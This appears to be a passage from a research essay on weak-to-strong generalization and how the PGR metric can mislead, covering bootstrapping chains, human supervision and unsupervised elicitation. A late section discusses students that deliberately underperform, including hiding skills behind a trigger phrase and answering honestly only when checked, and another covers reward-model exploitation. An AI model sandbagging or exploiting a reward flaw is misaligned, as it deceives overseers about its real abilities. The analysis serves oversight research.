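Researchers can widen the capability gap by using a larger student or a smaller supervisor, even if they keep the training method, data and test fixed. On OpenAI's 22 language datasets, PGR rose with larger students but fell with smaller supervisors. A trend in PGR as the gap widens therefore means little unless the researchers say which model they changed.

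### What to hold fixed

| Held fixed | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Students grow | How capable a model can one supervisor, such as a person, train well? |
| Capability gap | Supervisor and student both grow | Can each generation of models supervise the next? |
| Student | Supervisors shrink | How weak can supervision become before a given model stops benefiting from it? |

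Holding the supervisor fixed most closely resembles human supervision, because people do not become more capable with each new model. Holding the gap fixed suits bootstrapping, where models supervise their successors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, for example, reported success rates at a fixed gap of 400 Elo points. Holding the student fixed takes the least compute for studying wide gaps, since every comparison can use the same strong ceiling, but a tiny supervisor may make both more mistakes and different kinds of mistakes than a larger one.

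*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that the same 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a 7-billion-parameter supervisor than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The paper also found larger gains when a 3-billion model supervised a 7-billion one than when a 1.5-billion model supervised a 3-billion one, and took this as a sign that larger students make better use of weak supervision. But the supervisor had also doubled in size, so the larger gains could have come from either change.

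Researchers also have to decide how to measure the gap. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained 24 teacher models in four sizes, on six amounts of text. Model size times the amount of text gives a rough measure of compute. By this measure, a teacher with 8 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens (short pieces of text) is close to one with 0.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. But the larger teacher was much better at predicting new text, with a perplexity of 10.0 against 12.5 (lower is better). It also raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, compared with 1.5% for the smaller teacher. These gains are not PGRs, because the student also learned from real text, but they show that two supervisors about equally far from a student in compute can differ greatly in how much they help it.

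### How a steady PGR can hide a growing shortfall

The shortfall is the number of points by which the student misses its ceiling:

shortfall = (1 − PGR) × performance gap

If PGR stays at 0.8 while the capability gap widens from 10 points to 50, the unrecovered portion grows from 2 points to 10. Keeping it at 2 points would require PGR to rise to 0.96. Even if PGR rose to 0.9, 5 points would remain unrecovered.

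In chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, which used the same supervisor and naive fine-tuning for two OLMo2 students, PGR improved from 0.35 for the 7B student to 0.38 for the 13B student, while the shortfall worsened from 15.9 to 16.2 points. Both differences are small enough to be noise.

PGR can also stay steady while the supervisor's contribution changes. On the multiple-choice questions, the same two students had almost equal PGRs, but weak labels produced 48% as much improvement as correct labels for the 7B student and only 12% as much for the 13B student. The Qwen3 students showed no such decline, a difference between the two families that PGR alone would not have revealed.

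### Bootstrapping in chess

Chess was the task where PGR was highest across small gaps and fell as students grew, so Burns and colleagues reasoned that several small steps might work better than one large one. They trained models in chains, and only the weakest model in each chain learned from correct moves. It labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which then labeled puzzles for a larger one, and so on. Each chain had two intermediate models, so it took three rounds of training to reach the final student.

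As students grew, their accuracy leveled off with direct training but kept rising with bootstrapping, which improved PGR most for the larger students. Bootstrapping was the best method the team found for chess when GPT-4 was trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor.

Bootstrapping helped only slightly in preliminary experiments on the language tasks, and not at all in reward modeling. The researchers thought this made sense because PGR on those tasks was no lower across wide gaps than across small ones.

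That explanation is incomplete, because training students in a chain should help somewhat even when PGR is flat. Suppose the ceiling rises by 10 points at each of three steps, and every student has a PGR of 0.1, about the figure for reward modeling. If the weakest model supervises the largest student directly, that student recovers 3 of the 30 points. In a chain, the first student recovers 1 of 10 points, which leaves it 9 points below its ceiling. The second student's ceiling is 10 points higher, so it starts 19 points below and recovers 1.9. The third starts 27.1 points below and recovers 2.7. The chain recovers 5.6 points in total, for an overall PGR of 0.19, almost twice that of direct training.

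The effect may have been too small to notice. On a reward-modeling task with an 8-point gap, raising PGR from 0.10 to 0.19 would add only 0.7 points of accuracy. Alternatively, the intermediate models may have been worse supervisors than their accuracy suggests. An ordinary weak supervisor is trained on correct answers, but an intermediate model is trained on weak labels and may pass on mistakes that the next student can easily copy. If so, PGRs from ordinary experiments would overestimate how well a chain works.

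### Later experiments with chains

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a longer chain on chess, starting with Qwen3 0.6B as the supervisor and ending with Qwen3 14B. They tried it with randomly selected weak labels and with labels that passed their trust filter.

| Training | 4B accuracy | 8B accuracy | 14B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weak labels, directly from 0.6B | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random weak labels, chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
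| Filtered weak labels, directly from 0.6B | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered weak labels, chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct moves | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

Without the filter, the chain improved the largest student by only 1 point, but direct training had left it only 1.9 points below its ceiling. With the filter, the chain added 4.1 points and beat a single step from an 8B supervisor, which reached 46.1%. However, the researchers trained the filters on labeled puzzles along the way, so correct answers kept entering the chain. The experiment therefore does not show how far a chain could go on one initial set of human judgments.

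Other studies tried a single intermediate model. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) kept Mistral 7B as the final student and, for each weak supervisor, tried every model in between as the intermediate. This improved generalization and reduced deception, as defined in the study, apparently because the intermediate model's knowledge covered some cases that the original supervisor's did not. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), a weak model supervised GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then supervised GPT-4o mini. With the extra step, GPT-4o mini lost less accuracy from learning from weak answers, but still lost some.

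### An illustrative model of a long chain

These chains are too short to show what would happen over ten or twenty generations of models. A toy model, not fitted to any data, can illustrate what would matter.

Suppose each new model's ceiling is d points higher than the last one's. The first supervisor is at its own ceiling, and every student goes on to supervise the next. If the current student is 5 points short and the next ceiling is 10 points higher, the next student has a 15-point gap to close. With PGR written as p, the shortfall changes as follows:

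new shortfall = (1 − p) × (d + old shortfall)

With p = 0.5 and d = 10, the first student is 5 points short, the next 7.5 and the one after that 8.75. The shortfall approaches 10 points and stays there, because a student then faces a 20-point gap and recovers half of it. In general, it settles at

shortfall = (1 − p) × d / p

At p = 0.2, the shortfall is 40 points. In the long run, students in that chain still improve by 10 points per generation, but they are four generations behind where they would be if trained on correct labels. At p = 0.5, they are one generation behind.

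A constant PGR above zero, even a low one, therefore keeps the shortfall from growing without limit. But a short experiment would underestimate the final shortfall. After three generations at p = 0.2, the shortfall would be 19.5 points, less than half of the eventual 40.

The model also shows why researchers should say which supervisor a PGR is measured from. After ten generations at p = 0.5, the ceiling is 100 points above the first supervisor, and the student is about 10 points below the ceiling. Measured from the first supervisor, PGR is about 0.90, although no single step recovered more than half its gap.

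### When PGR falls as the gap grows

The result changes if PGR depends on the size of the performance gap, G. Each generation adds d points to the gap, and each student removes the points it recovers, p(G) × G:

next gap = G + d − p(G) × G

The chain can hold only if the recovered amount can reach d. Otherwise each student starts further below its ceiling than the last.

Suppose PGR depends on the gap G as p(G) = 0.5 × exp(−G/20), so that it is nearly 0.5 for tiny gaps and falls to 0.18 at 20 points. As the gap widens, there are more points to recover, but the student recovers a smaller share of them. The number of points recovered peaks at about 3.7, when the gap is 20. In a chain that starts with a small gap, the gap therefore levels off if the ceiling rises by 3 points per generation, but keeps widening if it rises by 5.

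| Generation | PGR, d = 3 | Shortfall, d = 3 | PGR, d = 5 | Shortfall, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.7 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 4.7 | 0.25 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 6.0 | 0.18 | 17.3 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 6.7 | 0.08 | 33.6 |

PGR falls in both chains, so a decline alone does not mean that supervision is failing. In the chain where supervision keeps working, PGR levels off at about 0.31 and the shortfall levels off at 6.8 points.

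The failing chain also seems to be working at first. For the first nine generations, each student beats its supervisor by more than the previous student did, with the improvement growing from 1.9 to 3.7 points. The improvements then start to shrink. An observer could detect the failure earlier by comparing each improvement with the 5 points that the ceiling gains per generation.

The size of the steps also matters. Splitting each generation of the failing chain into two steps of 2.5 points would keep it from failing, and it would then settle about 4.6 points short. The chain with 3-point steps would fail if its gap ever exceeded about 36 points, because students recover less than 3 points across gaps that wide. One unusually large jump in capability could widen the gap past that limit.

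The same pattern appears in theory. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple networks in which only the last layer learns. It scales errors so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. If the supervisor's error is e, the student's is at least e². A very large student trained on correct labels would have almost no error, so the gap is about e and PGR is at most 1 − e. This limit falls from 0.9 when the supervisor's error is 0.1 to 0.1 when it is 0.9. The most that can be recovered, e × (1 − e), peaks at 0.25 when e is 0.5.

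For one class of tasks, Oliveira and Paquette showed that a student can come close to this limit if training stops at the right time. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces its supervisor and PGR falls to zero.

In theory, PGR can also rise when both models improve. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) gives conditions under which the student's error shrinks faster than its supervisor's as models and datasets grow. PGR then approaches 1 because the student's error becomes negligible next to the supervisor's. This faster improvement is always possible when most of the supervisor's error is noise from its limited training data, provided researchers choose the student's size, data and training settings well.

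### What the chain model leaves out

The chain model needs a common scale that has no upper limit. Accuracy stops at 100%, so a ceiling cannot keep rising by 10 points, and an improvement from 50% to 60% may not represent the same change in ability as one from 85% to 95%. Ratings based on games between players, like those used in chess, have no such cap, but few tasks that matter for oversight have such ratings.

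The model also assumes that only the number of a supervisor's mistakes changes, not the kind. But Li and Cai showed that equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students, so the size of the gap does not determine PGR. By their formula, if the supervisor's squared error is 5 and the ceiling model's is 1, PGR can be anywhere from −0.25 to 1.

In a chain where each student supervises the next, the mix of errors is likely to change. Students tend to average out scattered mistakes and copy consistent ones, so the mistakes left after several generations may be mostly consistent. PGR could then fall from one generation to the next even if the capability gap stayed the same.

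Finally, the model assumes no sudden change in how students respond to weak labels. Yao and colleagues found such a change, which they call a phase transition, during pretraining. As a result, a student's early failures did not predict how later versions of it would perform.

The 2025 essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* argues that a student may have to be much more capable than its supervisor to imitate it exactly, just as a computer needs far more power than an old games console to emulate it. If so, PGR could look stable across moderate gaps and then drop suddenly once the student is capable enough to imitate its supervisor.

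According to the essay, imitation also becomes easier if the student's pretraining data includes a lot of text written by the supervisor. Newer models are probably trained on more text from older ones, so PGR could decline over the years even if the capability gap stayed the same.

### Measuring how PGR depends on the gap

Estimating p(G) would require a grid of supervisors and students from the same model family. Six model sizes would give 15 pairs in which the student is larger, and the grid would include all three designs. Researchers should record the supervisor's score and the student's ceiling separately, because a weak supervisor with a modest student can have the same gap as a good supervisor with an excellent student.

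Researchers could then add several supervisors that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. If PGR varies widely among them, no curve based only on the capability gap will predict it well. To forecast PGR in a chain of models where each supervises the next, researchers would also need supervisors that were trained on a weaker model's labels.

Researchers should either keep the number of weak labels the same across pairs or repeat the grid with several different numbers. Zeinalpour and Najafi showed that in some simple models, students beat their supervisors within two separate ranges of label counts but not between them. A trend measured with 10,000 labels might therefore not hold with 100,000.

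Checking whether a chain can hold is simpler in one respect, because the recovered amount, p(G) × G, is the student's score minus its supervisor's, so small gaps do not magnify its error as they do with PGR. The estimate must still be precise enough to distinguish 3.7 points from 5. With accuracies near 70% and independent errors, a standard error of 0.4 points would require about 26,000 test questions. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5 on the same questions, about 13,000 would be enough. Researchers would also need similarly precise scores for successive ceilings to estimate d.

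### Why the trend is hard to extrapolate

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists extrapolation across many orders of magnitude as an open question, and its own results show no consistent trend. As students grew, PGR rose on language tasks, fell in chess and stayed roughly flat in reward modeling. With only three kinds of task to go on, a forecaster has little basis for deciding which trend would apply to checking complicated code or a long research project.

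The widest gap in the study, about seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, exceeds the four that Leike estimated for supervising superhuman models. But the students were no more capable than GPT-4, so a forecast about superhuman systems has to extrapolate to more capable students, even if not to wider gaps. The most relevant evidence for this comes from experiments that hold the gap fixed while both models grow, which researchers can extend each year with newer models.

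Even on a single task, curves that fit the same data can give very different forecasts. The chain that failed had a PGR of 0.5 × exp(−G/20). If the true curve were 0.5 / (1 + G/20) instead, the PGR would differ by no more than 0.03 for gaps of up to 10 points. With 500 test questions, the standard error of a single PGR at a 10-point gap is about 0.25, so an experiment of that size would be too small to distinguish the two. Yet on the alternative curve, a student recovers 5 points across a 20-point gap, and the chain with 5-point steps holds, with a shortfall of 15 points. Measuring a 40-point gap, where the predicted PGRs are 0.07 and 0.17, would distinguish the curves better than adding more questions at small gaps.

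## Testing whether the result carries over to humans and superhuman models

A trend in PGR, however precisely measured, describes small models supervising larger ones. Applying it to people supervising superhuman systems assumes that the two situations are alike in the ways that affect the score. Burns and colleagues named several ways the situations may differ, and recommended testing how much the results change when an assumption is changed.

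### Models that can predict human judgments

Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. A superhuman model trained on human labels could therefore lower its loss by predicting those labels, including the mistakes, and its answers would be no better than a person's. The students in OpenAI's experiments were not pretrained to imitate small models, and larger students copied fewer mistakes, so PGR may be higher in these experiments than it would be with human supervisors.

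To test the extreme case, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt in the language tasks: "I think this is correct. What do you think?", or the same with "incorrect". The student could match every weak label by copying one word. Average PGR fell to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The 0.046 had an uncertainty of ±0.108, so it is not clearly above zero, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

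A real student would have to predict the human verdict, which is harder than reading it in the prompt. Researchers could study intermediate cases by giving the student a hint that matches the weak label only some of the time. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and the hint matches the supervisor's label equally often whether that label is right or wrong. When the hint contradicts the correct answer, following it improves the student's match with the labels only if the hint matches them more than 70% of the time. PGR should therefore fall only once the hint matches the labels more often than that.

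The risk that a model will imitate human mistakes is greatest where people are the worst judges. If people are right 95% of the time, copying their mistakes lowers a model's loss only if it can predict their verdicts extremely well, but if they are right 60% of the time, fairly crude predictions are enough. Measuring how well current models predict human answers to questions people often get wrong would show how close this problem is.

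Models already respond strongly to opinions in a prompt. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that try to get true answers from a model without labels for the task at hand. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to grade-school math problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. These methods apparently picked up the character's opinion more easily than the other distractions, and sometimes tracked it instead of which solution was right.

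### Answers the student has already read

The pretraining data for OpenAI's student models probably included human-level answers to questions like those in the language tasks. A superhuman model will not have comparable superhuman answers in its pretraining data, and may instead gain its abilities through, for example, reinforcement learning. Abilities gained that way could be harder to bring out. If so, today's scores overstate how much of the performance gap weak supervision would recover in superhuman models.

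The image-classification experiment is partial counter-evidence, since the DINO students recovered roughly half the gap without having seen a category label. But objects in different categories usually look different, so a model that has learned to tell images apart has probably learned much of what the labels describe. Pretraining may not separate safe code from unsafe code as clearly.

Awano and Suzuki's proof also gives some theoretical support, because it does not require the student to have seen the answers. But it assumes that pretraining has already narrowed down the possibilities, which might not hold for a superhuman skill. Yao and colleagues' tests on saved versions of Pythia and OLMo cannot show whether having seen the answers matters, because later versions had both read more human answers and developed better representations.

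Leakage may also affect some methods more than others. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five weakly labeled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the student. Prompting worked poorly for small students but matched or beat naive fine-tuning for the largest. They suspected that prompting benefits more from leakage because it works best on text similar to what the model was trained on. If they are right, a forecaster should give less weight to high scores from prompting.

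A direct test would compare two students pretrained on the same data, except that one student's data would omit all discussion of the task. Each student's PGR would need to be measured against its own strong ceiling. Pretraining two large models is expensive, and some relevant text would slip through any filter. A board game would be cheaper to study. One model could learn from human games and another through self-play until it is equally strong, and then both could train on the same weak labels. A much lower PGR for the self-taught model would suggest that leakage has inflated existing results.

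### Mistakes that people make

Student models average out scattered errors and copy consistent ones, so a small model is a good stand-in for human supervisors only if its mistakes are about as easy to learn as theirs. Burns and colleagues suggested having third-grade children label data for the strongest available models and checking whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors.

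Methods that raise PGR may also fail with human labels. Guo and Yang, whose method estimates how reliable each weak label is, acknowledged that people's labels are subjective and vary between annotators in ways their estimates may not capture. A small model can give a probability with every label, and OpenAI found its supervisor models' probabilities fairly trustworthy, but people usually just choose an answer.

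Chess provides some evidence from real human supervisors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on Lichess games by players rated up to a fixed limit. The models trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the standard Elo formula, a 500-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 95%. A third model, trained with a limit of 1500, did not surpass the players it learned from.

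Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a kind of majority vote. A weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder, but different players blunder in different positions. A model trained on all of them assigns some probability to each player's move, and the most common move is often better than any one player's choice. The gain appeared only when the model almost always chose its most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that picks moves in proportion to their learned probabilities can't beat the best of the players it learned from. They attribute the third model's failure to less diverse training data.

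This is encouraging for scattered human errors, but a majority vote preserves a mistake that most players make. The experiment also had no strong ceiling. Two of the models ended up near 1500, which may have been the limit for a network of this size. Training the same network on much stronger players' games would have tested this. Because the models had no pretraining, the study is evidence about averaging human errors, not about eliciting knowledge a model already has.

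*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment that more closely matches humans supervising a superhuman model. The task was to say which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman, with the correct answers taken from the bloggers' profiles. Five human annotators were right on about 60% of 100 test pairs, while a Llama model given correct labels reached 80.5%. When the researchers instead used the annotators' labels as examples in the prompt, the model performed below its ability.

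This result is not strong evidence that weak supervision by humans fails, because the labels contained very little information. There were only 48 of them, and 53.8% were correct, which is within the margin of error of guessing. A proper test would fine-tune the student on thousands of human labels. The 20-point gap between people and the ceiling is wide enough for a useful PGR.

The most informative comparison would pair each group of human supervisors with a small model that is equally accurate on the same questions, then train one student on each set of labels. If one student had a PGR of 0.5 and the other 0.3, the small model would be a poor substitute for the humans. If the strong model's ceiling were 20 percentage points above the supervisors' accuracy, about 3,000 test questions would be enough to detect that difference, assuming independent errors.

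### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

None of the three scores in the PGR formula can be measured on a task where nobody knows the right answers. In EleutherAI's own experiments, results varied so much from task to task that good generalization could not be assumed. EleutherAI concluded that developers supervising a superhuman model would need a validation set with labels more reliable than ordinary human judgment.

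One way around this is to treat hard questions as if people could not answer them. Researchers train a model on easy questions with correct labels, then test it on hard questions whose answers they know. If the model does well, people might be able to supervise superhuman work by labeling only what they understand.

Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles from Lichess to test whether training on easy problems helps models solve harder ones. Lichess rates puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300, and tested them on all puzzles and separately on those rated 2000 or higher. On the full test, even models fine-tuned on the easiest puzzles did well and beat the same models without fine-tuning. On the hard puzzles, they did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly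 worse. Fine-tuning often still helped on puzzles rated 1500 or higher, a few hundred points above the training data.

An average score can hide a failure on the hard questions that matter. Suppose a test has nine easy puzzles for every hard one, and the performance gap is equally wide on both. A student that recovers 80% of the gap on easy puzzles and none on hard ones has an overall PGR of 0.72. Reporting PGR separately for each level of difficulty would reveal the failure.

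Results on the language tasks were more encouraging. The researchers rated a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it, used only correct labels, and kept the number of training examples the same for every difficulty cutoff. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, but large models trained on easy examples often did well. In preliminary experiments that used GPT-4 to judge which questions were harder, easy-to-hard generalization improved more steeply with model size than ordinary weak-to-strong generalization did. However, GPT-4's ratings were noisy and it tended to rate long questions as hard, so some of the "hard" questions may have been easy.

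These tests also leave out label errors, which in practice interact with how well the student generalizes to harder questions. Shi and colleagues found that filtering out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, and a student trained on them may then generalize poorly to hard ones. A combined test would train the student on weak labels for easy questions and calculate PGR separately at each higher difficulty level. If PGR falls steadily as difficulty rises, there is little reason to expect it to recover beyond the hardest questions people can check.

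### Superhuman tasks with checkable answers

The other way to deal with the lack of correct answers is to find tasks that people judge badly but whose answers they can establish by other means. The blog posts are one example, because the bloggers had recorded the answer. Predictions about the future are another, since people can wait to see what happens. In chess, a strong engine can grade moves that human players misjudge.

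Formally verified mathematics may be the best candidate for this test. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so people can rely on its result without understanding the proof. An experiment could use claims that have already been formally proved or disproved. People with limited training would read an informal argument for each claim and judge whether the claim is true. The student model would train on their judgments and the ceiling model on the checker's results, and researchers would test both on new claims. They could then calculate PGR even when the model is much better at the mathematics than its supervisors.

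The test needs claims with a disproof as well as claims with a proof, because failing to find a proof does not make a claim false. Someone also has to confirm that the formal version of each claim means the same thing as the informal one. The harder problem is that checkable tasks are atypical, because developers can train models directly on a checker's verdicts. This training probably makes the concept of a valid proof very prominent inside the model. Weak labels might elicit that concept easily and still fail to elicit a judgment about whether a plan is safe, for which no checker exists. A low PGR in mathematics would therefore be more informative than a high one.

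### Labels the model makes for itself

Unsupervised elicitation avoids human errors by leaving out human labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe it as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together according to the model:

1. The program gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
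2. It picks another example and asks the model which label is most likely, given all the other examples and their labels.
3. It fixes contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that both have the label "true".
4. It keeps the new label if the whole set becomes easier to predict and more consistent. Otherwise it may still keep the label, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.
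5. After many rounds, the researchers fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

On the blog posts, this reached 79.7%, almost the same as training on correct labels and far above the human annotators. It also came within about a point of training on correct labels when judging math solutions (77.0% against 78.1%) and answering questions about common misconceptions (90.9% against 92.0%). On comparisons of chat replies, it scored 68.0%, while training on one person's label per example gave 65.5%. This difference is less certain because the test had only 933 comparisons.

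ICM could therefore serve as the label-free baseline in a PGR experiment. Its results also complicate the earlier finding that random errors do the least harm. The model did worse when the examples in its prompt had randomly corrupted labels than when they had ICM's labels, even though both sets were equally accurate. The researchers suspected that ICM's labels, despite their mistakes, better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

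ICM fails when the model has no reason to favor the intended idea. The researchers built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. Even very unreliable human labels might have helped, because they would have indicated what "better" meant. Only the supervisor can specify the task, and a PGR experiment could isolate this contribution by using arbitrary preferences that the student can't guess.

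### Failures that a benchmark would miss

OpenAI's alignment plan assumes that ideas such as honesty will be natural enough to a superhuman model that people can elicit them. Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when another idea is more prominent. They used political statements that had one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When they asked in the prompt which statements were accurate, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels.

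They also tested training data with few or no examples of the thing to be detected, as a developer might have when looking for malicious code. The models had to rank sequences of computer commands by how safe they were. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them had an ROC AUC above 0.75. An easy-to-hard method ignored this data and learned to recognize truth from simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model, so easy-to-hard generalization can work between surprisingly different tasks if the model is capable enough.

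In a third test, the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the math. According to a summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but none was reliable on all three tests.

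Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training or any other fine-tuning, and mixing math with politics is rather artificial. Still, their criticism applies to PGR benchmarks too. OpenAI's language tasks have definite answers and equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples. Burns and colleagues themselves reported poor results with confidence losses when one answer was much more common than the other. A high PGR on balanced data may therefore not carry over to rare threats. Without an answer key, developers would not notice the failure until it caused visible harm. Adding an unbalanced dataset and a prominent but misleading feature to the standard experiment would be an easy way to look for such failures in advance.

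### Training another model against the student

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor predictor of how it behaves in use, because reinforcement learning may train another model to produce the rare replies that the reward model wrongly rates as excellent.

Suppose one reply in 1,000 exploits a flaw that gives it the highest possible score. The flaw barely affects test accuracy, so PGR could be close to 1. If a developer samples 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it exploits the flaw is about 1.6%. With 1,000 samples, the chance is 63%. Reinforcement learning can raise it further, because each success makes similar replies more likely.

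Burns and colleagues left testing this to later work. Their alignment plan assumes either that the elicited judgments will be robust enough or that only a little optimization will be needed. They also describe a less demanding option, in which people question the student by hand and use it as an adviser. This puts much less optimization pressure on its judgments.

The nearest evidence comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues, who used a version of ICM to label 5,000 preference pairs with the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet and trained a reward model on them. They trained one assistant against this reward model for 250,000 episodes, and a second against a reward model built from production-quality human labels. The two assistants were equally good on average, but the first did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

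This shows that a reward model built without human labels can keep working through a realistic amount of training. But the final evaluation used another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, which could make some of the same errors. The labels also came from a strong model rather than a weak supervisor, so the result covers only part of the weak-to-strong case.

A fuller test would build three reward models: the weak supervisor's, the student's and the ceiling model's. Researchers would train a separate assistant against each and have trusted judges rate the assistants' replies at several points during training. Putting those ratings into the PGR formula would show how much of the benefit of good supervision reaches the assistant. If this ratings-based PGR falls during training while the student's test accuracy stays the same, the PGR calculated from test accuracy overstated the student's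 usefulness. Researchers would also need the raw ratings, because the ceiling model may have flaws too, and all three assistants could get worse together.

### Students that underperform on purpose

All of these tests assume that the student does not make mistakes on purpose. Burns and colleagues explicitly assumed that pretrained base models will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals, and so will not deceive their developers. They said their plan depended on this assumption, but did not claim it was necessarily true.

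If a student could deliberately underperform, its PGR could be too high or too low, depending on when it did so. In the example below, the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student's real abilities would give it a PGR of 0.5.

| What happens | Student score | Ceiling score | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberate underperformance | 75% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Only when trained on weak labels | 63% | 90% | 0.10 |
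| Only when trained on correct labels | 75% | 78% | 0.83 |
| In both cases, never exceeding 70% | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |

In the last case, PGR is perfect even though 20 points of ability remain hidden, because the formula does not account for a strong ceiling that is too low.

Training on correct labels does something to discourage a student from deliberately underperforming, because every deliberate mistake raises its loss. Weak labels discourage this less, because the training rewards a student for repeating its supervisor's errors. Deliberate underperformance would then look the same as ordinary imitation. The hardest case to detect would be a student that answers honestly only when people can check its answers. Its PGR would accurately measure its performance on the test, but would not show how it behaves on the work that people need help supervising.

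Researchers could study part of this problem by training a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, then fine-tuning it on weak labels without the phrase. Since they would know the model's real ability, they could see how much of it the weak labels recover and whether the measured ceiling is too low. A model that hid its abilities for its own reasons might resist training more than one trained to hide them, so recovering the skill would be weaker evidence than failing to recover it.

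## Checking the score against direct tests of oversight

Even if people replaced the weak supervisor, a PGR of 1 would not show that they could check the trained model's work. In a PGR experiment, the supervisor labels examples that the strong model neither chose nor produced. Overseeing a system in use means judging what it produces, often along with its own explanation of why the work is good. Other experiments test this kind of judgment directly, and their results can differ sharply from PGR.

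### Is weak-to-strong generalization an alignment technique?

The experiment is a small-scale analogy for people supervising superhuman AI, and researchers use PGR to score the methods they test in it. Many researchers also treat weak-to-strong generalization as a method in its own right. For example, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses it as an alignment strategy alongside debate.

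A method should specify what a developer does. In debate, developers train a model by rewarding whichever copy persuades the judge. "Weak-to-strong generalization" on its own specifies only that developers train on flawed labels, as they already do with human labels, and hope that the model generalizes well. The confidence loss and bootstrapping are specific techniques, but the general term doesn't refer to a particular one.

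A related objection is that a strong model that isn't trying to deceive anyone could label the data itself, more accurately than a weak model could. But the weak labels also specify the task, which the strong model can't always guess, as the experiment with poems about the sun showed.

The best reply to the first objection is that weak-to-strong generalization is both a phenomenon and the research area that studies it. Sometimes a student learns what its teacher was trying to demonstrate instead of what the teacher actually demonstrated. A developer could turn this into an alignment technique by specifying how people give demonstrations and how the model learns from them. People would ultimately have to be the teachers, although a trusted weaker model might supply some extra data.

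PGR measures how strongly weak-to-strong generalization appeared with one training procedure, one task and one pair of models. This is useful to a developer who wants to train a reward model on human labels, but much less useful to one who needs people to catch the strong model's mistakes.

### People working with an unreliable assistant

The first sandwiching experiment tested whether people could get reliable answers out of a model they couldn't fully trust. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight*, Bowman and colleagues gave participants 100 multiple-choice questions from specialized exams and 100 about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes. They had five minutes for each story question, which was not enough time to read the story.

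| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than unaided people or the model alone. Using the unaided people's performance as the supervisor's score in the PGR formula, and the experts' performance as the ceiling, gives 0.55 and 0.63. Unlike ordinary PGRs, these numbers measure how much the supervisors' own judgment improved, and no student model was involved.

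Part of the improvement came from questioning the assistant. Participants asked it about each answer option separately and reset the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistencies. They also learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. A supervisor who only writes labels cannot do any of this.

The experiment also measured whether people knew when they were wrong, which PGR does not capture. Access to the model raised participants' average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80% and moved them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On 84 of the questions, their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct.

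The test was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each group of five for doing too well without help. This kept the remaining participants less capable than the model, but may have made the assistance look more useful than it was.

### Judging debates and one-sided arguments

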